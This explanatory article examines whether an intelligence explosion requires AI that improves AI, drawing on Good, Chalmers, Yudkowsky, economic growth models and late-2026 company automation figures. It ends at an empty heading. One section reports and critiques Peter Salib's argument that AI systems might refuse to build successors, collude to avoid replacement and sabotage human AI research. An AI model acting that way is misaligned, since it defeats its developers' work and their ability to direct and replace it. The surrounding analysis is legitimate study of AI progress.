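# Recursive self-improvement as a condition for an intelligence explosion, and whether withholding research capabilities from AI could delay one

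## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then contributes more to building the next. The term covers systems that change themselves and systems that build successors, whether people do most of the work or none of it. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that this process would drive. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, when computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. By 2026 the companies that build the most capable models were publishing figures on how much of the companies' own research those models do.

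Anyone who wants to delay or prevent an intelligence explosion needs to know whether it requires AI that can improve AI, or whether something else could produce the same runaway progress. They also need to know whether withholding that ability would delay it. Withholding could mean keeping AI research knowledge out of a model, blocking the model from helping with such research, or forbidding people to use it for that purpose. Pacing is the broader aim of limiting the speed of automated AI research through company policy, law or treaty. Both withholding and pacing may create an overhang, in which chips and other unused potential accumulate during the restriction and progress is faster once it ends.

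### Good's argument and its hidden step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

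The argument takes up two sentences and depends on a step that Good left unstated. A machine that designs one better machine produces only one improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, points out that an explosion needs the process to repeat, so that the second machine designs a third and the third a fourth. Repetition alone is not enough, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability designs a successor that scores 110, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before (5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25). The machines would keep improving forever but never reach 120. An explosion also requires each new system to be better at designing AI by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Good assumed this when he wrote "unquestionably",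 and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces the argument to a 1959 paper by Good and identifies Alan Turing as a forerunner. Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good gave a more concrete version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before the famous one. He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a baby, then a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In a note to the essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred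 before in any science", which is a claim about speed and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

The teaching step bears directly on withholding because the builders could leave it out. The later 1965 version omits this step, and skill at machine design comes with skill at everything else. Under that definition, a machine that cannot design machines is not ultraintelligent, and the practical question becomes how capable a machine can get in other respects without this skill.

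Good considered some ways the process might stall. He thought that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but that it could then improve itself by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. His predicted dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in the 1965 paper he judged it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

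### One trip round the loop

At an AI company, the work of improving AI consists of many tasks, rather than the single act in which one machine designs another in Good's picture. Progress draws on four inputs: the labour of researchers, compute (the computing power available for training, running and experimenting on models), data, and algorithms, which here include model design and training methods. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the labour roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide who gets how much compute. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides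 the work more finely, into over sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

One cycle of the loop might begin with a researcher who suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if its training began with the easier material. Someone writes the code for the change and an evaluation to measure whether it helps. The team then trains a few small models with and without the change, because a full-sized training run is too expensive for testing a guess. If the small models improve, the team repeats the test on larger ones, since a gain at one size may not hold at another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports such a case, in which AI agents did very well on an open research problem but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

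An idea that survives goes into the main training run along with many others. Engineers watch that run for crashes and misbehaviour, and if it goes well, it produces a better model than the last one. The loop closes when the company uses the new model for the next round of ideas, code and tests. According to Toner and colleagues, this often happens before the public release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same sequence and adds that a failure at any step can constrain the whole loop.

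AI can contribute to each of the four inputs. It supplies labour when it writes and debugs code. It also supplies data. An employee of a leading company told the Georgetown workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have made. Researchers have used AI to find a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks rely on. AI could also increase compute by designing better chips.

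The software loop is the feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. It gets particular attention because it doesn't require building new factories. Its behavior depends partly on the generation time, which is how long it takes an AI system to help build a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates how widely this time varies. An AI system can improve its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, within seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades.

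The loop's behaviour also depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. If *r* is one half, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so in the basic model the loop accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. This model leaves out the compute bottleneck, the point at which extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

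### Assistance, automation, acceleration and singular growth

People who say recursive self-improvement has begun and people who say it is years away often mean different things by the term. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, found that the leading companies do not share a definition. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others count only AI that pursues the goal autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and so it writes, "We are not there yet." Thickstun and Anthropic can both be right, because they define the term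 differently. It is clearer to sort the facts under four descriptions.

When AI assists human researchers, the research speed-up is the pace of AI progress with AI help divided by the pace without it. Any work that people still do limits this speed-up. If researchers spend nine-tenths of their time on tasks that AI then learns to do instantly, and the remaining tenth choosing what to try, research can go at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, as human review of code became a new bottleneck when models produced more code.

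Automated AI research means that AI systems design, code, run and judge experiments themselves. When they do all of this, human work no longer limits the pace of research. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. A company could therefore score 4 on every task and still have a person involved in every cycle of improvement.

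Acceleration depends on the shape of the progress curve, whoever does the research. If AI took over all research and ran at a constant ten times the human pace, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts this as dangerous in its own right, but the curve would have the same shape as before. Progress can also accelerate before AI does all the research. Anthropic thinks the most likely near future is one in which gains compound while people still set research directions and judge results, and Epoch AI notes that on some definitions an explosion could start well before full automation. The experts at the Georgetown workshop could not agree on whether acceleration will come at all. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research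 works and would interpret the same data differently.

Growth is singular when a quantity in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. This is the strict sense of "singularity", a word that futurists also use loosely for almost any great turning point in technology. Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers responsible for the next doubling are AI programs running on those computers. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The doubling times add up to four years, so computing speed in this model becomes infinite at that point.

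Four quantities that all start at 1 show how far these kinds of growth differ.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Faster than exponential (multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on) | Singular (doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
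| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | no value |

An exponential curve gets steeper on a graph, but its growth rate stays constant, in this case at 100% a year. Growth is faster than exponential when the rate itself keeps rising, and the rate can rise indefinitely without the quantity ever reaching infinity. The singular quantity grows slowly for most of the four years. It only catches up with linear growth after three years, and it passes 1,024 about a day and a half before the fourth year ends. Early measurements are therefore a poor guide to which curve a process is following.

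Hardly anyone expects a real quantity of this kind to become infinite. Solomonoff's example requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, finite gains cannot add up to infinity in a finite time. An explosion in Good's sense, meaning progress far faster than in any science so far, does not require infinite growth.

### The position in late 2026

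The leading AI companies say that they are automating their own research but still rely on people to direct it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic announced the same month that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. At OpenAI people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that the company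 still called humans "central to AI development". OpenAI has written that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

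## The argument that an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI

The requirement is trivially true for anyone who defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, and most definitions do. The open question is about the underlying event, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability, and whether it could happen if AI contributed nothing to the research. The argument that it could not goes roughly like this:

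1. As AI gets better, further improvements get harder to find.
2. Progress can therefore keep speeding up only if the effort that goes into finding improvements grows at an ever faster rate.
3. Human researchers cannot supply that growth, because their brains stay the same and their numbers rise slowly.
4. Nothing else can supply it either, apart from AI that does more or better research as it improves.
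5. So an accelerating rise in AI capability requires AI that improves AI.

The conclusion is that an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI, not that such AI would be enough to cause one. The first nuclear reactor illustrates the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the reactor to introduce the subject, though not as evidence about AI. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. A chain reaction needs this feedback, but the reaction can still level off when the feedback is present. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then flattened. The level kept climbing only once each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron (the figure was 1.0006). It then doubled every two minutes until the team shut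 the reaction down. AI that improves AI could likewise exist for years without an explosion.

### Chalmers's steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument in stages. In his notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

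1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is no smarter than the original. Machine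 learning, which AI companies now use, does look extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

The second premise doesn't require AI to do any research, because people could extend the method themselves. Only the third premise involves recursion. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, and suppose that a designer who is 10% more intelligent can always design a system that is 10% more intelligent again. The 49th generation would then be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began. Chalmers calls the second supposition the proportionality thesis. Good left it unstated, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against it. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

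If the thesis holds and no defeater intervenes, AI+ is sufficient for AI++. This differs from the claim in the numbered argument above. Chalmers does not try to show that people could never reach AI++ by continuing to extend the method without AI's help.

Chalmers's more formal version of the argument is more useful for the question of withholding. It replaces general intelligence, which many people doubt can be measured across different kinds of system, with any self-amplifying ability. An ability is self-amplifying if having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming is his example. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, explode only if they rise along with the self-amplifying one, and Chalmers considers it an open question how closely they do. On this version, a restriction would have to limit AI's skill at building AI in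 particular. Chalmers briefly considered building AI that lacks certain abilities. He thought this would correspondingly limit any explosion involving such systems, but he expected the arrangement to be unstable because somebody would eventually build systems without the limits.

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail to happen into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to build anything above themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation.
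- **Correlation obstacles.** The self-amplifying ability may grow without bringing along the abilities that people care about.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may have the ability to build better systems and not use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention.

He thought a lack of desire and deliberate prevention were the most likely of these to stop an explosion, though far from certain to. When he raised prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try it, because a foreign power might then get there first. Withholding research capabilities falls under more than one of his headings, because keeping research knowledge out of a model removes the ability, while refusing help or forbidding its use leaves the ability in place but stops people from using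 it.

### Fixed and improving optimisers

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplies most of the case for the third and fourth premises of the numbered argument. His central contrast is between an optimiser (whatever process does the improving) that stays the same while its product improves, and one that improves along with its product.

Natural selection is of the first kind. It produced larger and better brains over millions of years, but the process of mutation and selection hardly changed. Evolution could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next change to the species' DNA. Human engineering is close to the first kind as well. Engineers have repeatedly doubled the number of transistors on a chip, with brains of about the same size and design as those of people who had no chips. The example does not fit perfectly, because engineers use computers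 to design chips with billions of transistors, but those computers have not improved the engineers' brains.

Yudkowsky then asks what happens when the product becomes the optimiser, which he calls "folding in" the curve. The simplest case is Solomonoff's, in which researchers run on the computers they are speeding up, so each doubling of speed takes less time than the last. Yudkowsky does not trust the resulting dates, and he expects better ways of thinking to matter more than faster thinking. But he does conclude that if people could climb the curve at a steady pace, researchers who improve as they climb should go faster.

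Yudkowsky once put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed computers improving at their historical rate even after a cheap computer matched a billion human brains. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. On that view AI does improve AI, but progress doesn't accelerate, because the problems get harder exactly as fast as the researchers get better. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a strange coincidence, since the problems would have to start getting harder just when machines took over the research. The economist Robin Hanson's more basic complaint is that nobody has measured "difficulty" or "optimisation power". He argues that forecasts should rest on quantities with a track record. Hanson has a point, since neither side has measured how AI research responds to better researchers. The folding argument therefore gives a reason to expect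 faster progress, but doesn't show how much faster or for how long.

### Taking AI out of the research

One way to test whether an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI is to imagine that AI contributes nothing to research. Models would write no code for their developers, generate no practice environments and help with no chip designs. Companies would still make progress by buying more chips, training larger models, hiring more people and finding better algorithms, as they did before models could help. They might even reach superintelligence this way.

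The pace need not keep rising, however, and a standard model from economics shows why. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If L stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. With β at 1, technology that took one year to double would take two years to double again, and then four. If L grows by a steady percentage each year, A settles into steady percentage growth too. For A to accelerate, the growth rate of the workforce would have to keep rising, and human workforce growth cannot do that for long.

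The equation has no term for chips, but a surge of spending on them could raise the pace of AI progress for some years, as could a lucky breakthrough. Either would give a single jump, though, and the pace would keep rising only if the gains fed back into the effort. Such feedback has not always come from AI. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in line with its size, which fits a loop in which more people have more ideas and the ideas support more people. The fourth premise of the numbered argument, that only AI can supply the growth, is therefore its weakest. Factories that make more factories, or an economy whose growth pays for ever more chips, might also supply it.

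In a footnote, Yudkowsky ran his own version of the test by imagining a century in which nobody improves on the human brain by any means. He guessed that it would produce roughly as much technological change as the twentieth century did, but called this a hunch and invited correction. His version rules out genetically engineered people and brains linked by computer as well as AI. It therefore suggests that acceleration needs researchers who get better, but that these could be enhanced humans. Chalmers also allows for enhanced humans, but expects them to be at most a first stage, because biological tissue is slow.

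A constant speed-up from AI, even a tenfold one, would not be enough either. In Jones's equation it would act like a larger workforce of constant size, and doublings would still take longer and longer. Only a contribution that grows as AI improves can drive acceleration. If the fourth premise is right, a restriction could prevent an explosion by keeping AI's contribution from growing, without removing AI from research altogether.

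### What counts as improving AI

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI could mean that a system must rewrite itself, or more broadly that AI must help build successor systems, with or without people. The narrow version is false, because progress could accelerate at a company whose models designed entirely new models, even if no system ever changed its own code. The machine Good originally described also designed other machines.

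Yudkowsky argues for the broad reading of recursive self-improvement, which includes AI that writes a new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. He criticises narrower definitions that make an explosion look impossible. Matt Mahoney, for example, counts an isolated system as improving itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce it, increases. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. Yudkowsky accepts the proof but points out that nobody has shown that a machine must increase its Kolmogorov complexity, or be isolated, to invent powerful technology.

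The broad reading also has a problem, because it counts almost any help. When a programmer lets a model finish a line of training code, AI is already helping to improve AI. The condition has therefore been met, and this is little evidence of whether an explosion is near. The choice of reading also determines how much a rule withholding research capabilities from AI would have to cover. A ban on systems that modify themselves would leave nearly all current AI research at the leading companies unaffected.

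Yudkowsky thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine would be enough to start an explosion, but that a far less capable AI could also start one. After all, natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of computer science. He also reasons that if many very fast copies of an AI with the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann could not build anything better than themselves, then people could not either. He guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between the simplest self-optimising programs of 2013 and these von Neumann copies. An AI at the threshold might be very good at computer science but poor at persuading people. Chalmers adds that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human intelligence overall, though he saw no clear example of one.

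### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. He argues that a system that learns only from its own output is like a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Improvement, in his view, needs variety and signals from outside, and many AI agents running on the same trained model supply little variety. Recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Salvaggio doubts that these gains carry over to the rest of research. He cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they did not respond well to feedback or abandon approaches that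 had plainly failed.

On the broad reading, recursive self-improvement does not require an identifiable self. A whole research operation improves, including its models, people, software and chips, and each experiment gives it new information because a training run succeeds or fails regardless of what the model predicted. Salvaggio's objection is stronger when it concerns judgement. He quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a bet that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Automatic tests provide that signal for code, but no comparable test shows whether a research question is worth asking. Where people still have to decide, they limit the speed of the loop. This is a reason to doubt that AI's present contribution is sufficient for an explosion, but it does not affect the claim that some such contribution is necessary. The study also tested particular agents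 at a particular time, so it is weak evidence about what later agents will be unable to do.

### Whether an AI would be willing

The arguments so far assume that an AI able to build a stronger one would do it. Yudkowsky deliberately sets aside the question of whether it would, reasoning that almost any goal is easier to reach with more capability. Good and Chalmers had both mentioned that a machine might decline. Peter Salib, a law professor, develops this possibility into a full argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). If he is right, an intelligence explosion would require AI that is willing to improve AI as well as able to. Salib writes of AI "fearing" things but says that readers may take such words as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

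Salib first claims that a stronger AI threatens a weaker one for the same reasons that it threatens people. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard for any maker. He imagines an AI that people trained to produce paper clips but that came to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. If it trains a stronger successor with the same rewards, the successor may come to value casting metal instead, and the two will compete for metal. Researchers saw a similar failure on a small scale when they rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI could not simply copy its real goals into a successor, because those goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

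The second claim is that AI systems will probably recognise this danger before they can remove it. Salib considers three abilities: improving AI, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. He argues that, whatever order these emerge in, an AI will hold back while it can see the risk but cannot yet align a successor. Salib thinks seeing the risk is the easiest of the three, since most people can do it, and alignment the hardest, since nobody has done it yet. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

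Salib's third claim is that AI systems could cooperate to avoid self-improvement even if each was tempted to improve itself. They might show one another their code, or predict one another's behavior because they are copies, and coordination would be easier at first because there would be few of them. Salib suggests that they might even sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger AI.

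Each claim can fail. The first can fail because some improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals. Salib concedes this for faster hardware, and better tools or short-lived copies might be nearly as safe. The second claim assumes an AI that has settled goals of its own and something to lose by going ahead. But companies retire old models anyway, and an AI that expects to be replaced might do better by helping to shape its replacement than by standing aside. The third claim is hard to reconcile with the first, because systems that cannot read their own goals would have trouble verifying one another's by exchanging code, as Salib acknowledges in a note. Chalmers had also pointed out that a single system that values building its successor would be enough, provided it came first.

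Even if all three claims are true, they apply only to AI that acts on its own initiative. Salib allows that people could build superintelligence without help from AI, or might build it using AI tools that have no sense of their own goals. On the broad reading, an intelligence explosion may therefore depend on the developer's willingness rather than the AI's. Salib reported that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could already explain why a stronger AI might endanger a weaker one. Far more capable models now do a growing share of the work on their own successors because their developers assign it to them. Being able to describe the risk has not stopped AI from contributing, although this does not refute a prediction about independent agents, because these models work under human supervision.

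## Routes to explosive growth that do not need AI to redesign itself

Economic growth has accelerated before without machine intelligence, and several economists think that machines could accelerate it again by doing ordinary work. If they are right, an AI that never works on training algorithms could still help set off explosive growth, and a ban on AI that improves AI software would leave other routes open.

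### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The longest acceleration on record is that of the human population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it with two assumptions. One is that each person is equally likely to invent something however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The other assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus: better technology supports more people, and population rises until income falls back to the level at which growth stops. Together they give

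growth rate of p = g / (1 − α) × p

Here p is population, g is how inventive each person is, and α is the exponent that links labour to output when land is fixed. The growth rate is proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this model, population follows the same pattern as Solomonoff's speed-doubling computers and also reaches infinity at a finite date.

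The historical estimates roughly fit the equation. In the year 1, there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06% a year. By 1960, there were 3 billion, and the rate was 2%. The equation fits earlier periods less well, since the population in the year 1 was 34 times as large as in 5000 BC but was growing less than twice as fast.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and the evidence from 1500 fits this. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to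 make bone tools. On Flinders Island everyone had died out. If technology were independent of population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. This is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer's model also predicted less than a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas.

Historians of growth still disagree about the pattern. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. A commenter on that post replied that acceleration requires much less than proportionality. The commenter estimated that since 10,000 BC the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so doubling the economy raised its growth rate by nearly half. Extended forward, that curve also becomes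 infinite at a finite date.

The actual population did not follow the curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used a similar equation to predict that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but that the equation's forecasts stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Better technology then stopped producing faster population growth, because people chose to have fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, this happens because technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and at high incomes birth rates fall.

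Kremer's loop shows that growth can in principle accelerate without AI. But the loop is no longer a practical alternative, because new ideas now raise incomes instead of population.

### Machines that replace workers

Machines that could do people's jobs would restore the link between economic output and the supply of labour, because an economy could invest its profits in building more machines but not in producing more adults. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked how fast such an economy would grow. They defined growth as explosive if world output rose by more than 30% a year.

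One of their models leaves out technological progress entirely. Output depends on capital and on workers, who may be human or digital. Each year the economy saves a share *s* of its output and spends part of the savings on more digital workers, at *c* dollars each. Chips do not get cheaper and nobody invents anything. With American figures for labour and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

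Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that a digital worker would cost about $15,000. That was the 2023 price of enough computation to match the human brain, based on an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, explosive growth requires the economy to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past.

The calculation assumes AI software that is as efficient as the brain and can do an average worker's job. Somebody has to develop that software first, and the model does not cover how. Restricting automated AI research could therefore delay the start of this route, even if it had no effect afterwards.

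Growth in this model is fast but doesn't accelerate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain what would make it accelerate, using the example of machines that build machines. If each machine can build a fixed number of others a year, their number grows exponentially. If technology also improves, their number might double in the first year and triple in the second.

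Trammell and Korinek find that machines that copy themselves are a more dependable source of fast growth than machines that improve themselves. Automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not, because ideas get harder to find. Using an estimate for the whole American economy, they calculate that automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. There could still be a large temporary burst of growth. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. They also note that returns to research have been far better in chips and software than in the wider economy, so automating research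 in those two areas might be enough to produce explosive growth.

A common objection is that land and raw materials would run short. Trammell and Korinek answer it with a model in which natural resources earn a fixed 5% of income. Growth no longer accelerates, but it settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so 1% progress a year gives 20% growth. Work that only people can do is a more serious difficulty. If the economy needs such work, each additional machine adds less to output. Erdil and Besiroglu also take regulation seriously, though they think it would need lasting global cooperation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

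Output could grow explosively without an intelligence explosion, for example if an economy kept adding robots that never became more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how explosive growth could still lead to an intelligence explosion. More capable AI produces more output, which pays for more chips and generates more data, and these make AI more capable. No step in this loop requires a better algorithm. The loop already operates inside AI companies, which spend their revenue on chips.

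The strength of each link determines whether the loop can accelerate by itself. Suppose a 1% rise in capability brought in 2% more revenue, and 1% more chips and data raised capability by 0.4%. Each 1% gain in capability would then lead to a further gain of 0.8%, and progress would slow down. If 1% more chips and data raised capability by 0.6% instead, the further gain would be 1.2%, and progress would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the one through algorithms.

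### Software, chip technology and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more chips. Having better chips, or more of them, improves AI even if its software stays the same, because developers can train larger models and run more copies.

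| Loop | What improves | Time for one trip round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and techniques applied after training | About 3 months to train a new model, less for changes made after training | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Many months | 65% | About a million times |
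| Chip production | The number of chips | Years | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The gains are measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. All the figures are rough, and the chances assume that AI already does all the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing as many new chips as there are old ones takes perhaps a year. Davidson and colleagues give this loop better odds than software because each doubling of research inputs has historically brought about five doublings in the computation that a dollar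 buys. Those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as people, so AI that supplied only the thinking would bring smaller gains. A weak form of the loop has existed for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

The chip production loop needs robots that can mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Davidson and colleagues think it is the most likely of the three loops to accelerate once it exists, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. But a new chip factory takes years to build, and robotics has advanced more slowly than most other kinds of AI.

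Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design and finally chip production. They argue that if the software feedback loop proved too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, the loops in chip design and production could still cause one. In their gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until AI is doubling its effective compute every few months or faster.

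Blocking the software loop would have a somewhat different effect from the loop being too weak to cause an explosion. In the gradual version, where it is too weak, AI still does the software research. Under a restriction, people would do it, and they would have to bring AI up to the level of a chip engineer, and later of a factory workforce, at their own pace. The odds in the table assume that AI can already do those jobs, so they overstate how easily the chip loops could take over from a blocked software loop.

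*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to produce explosive growth. That figure is low partly because the model does not allow tasks that only people can do to hold back everything else. It also counts tasks in software research, so restricting AI there would raise the share needed elsewhere.

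### Whether the precondition survives

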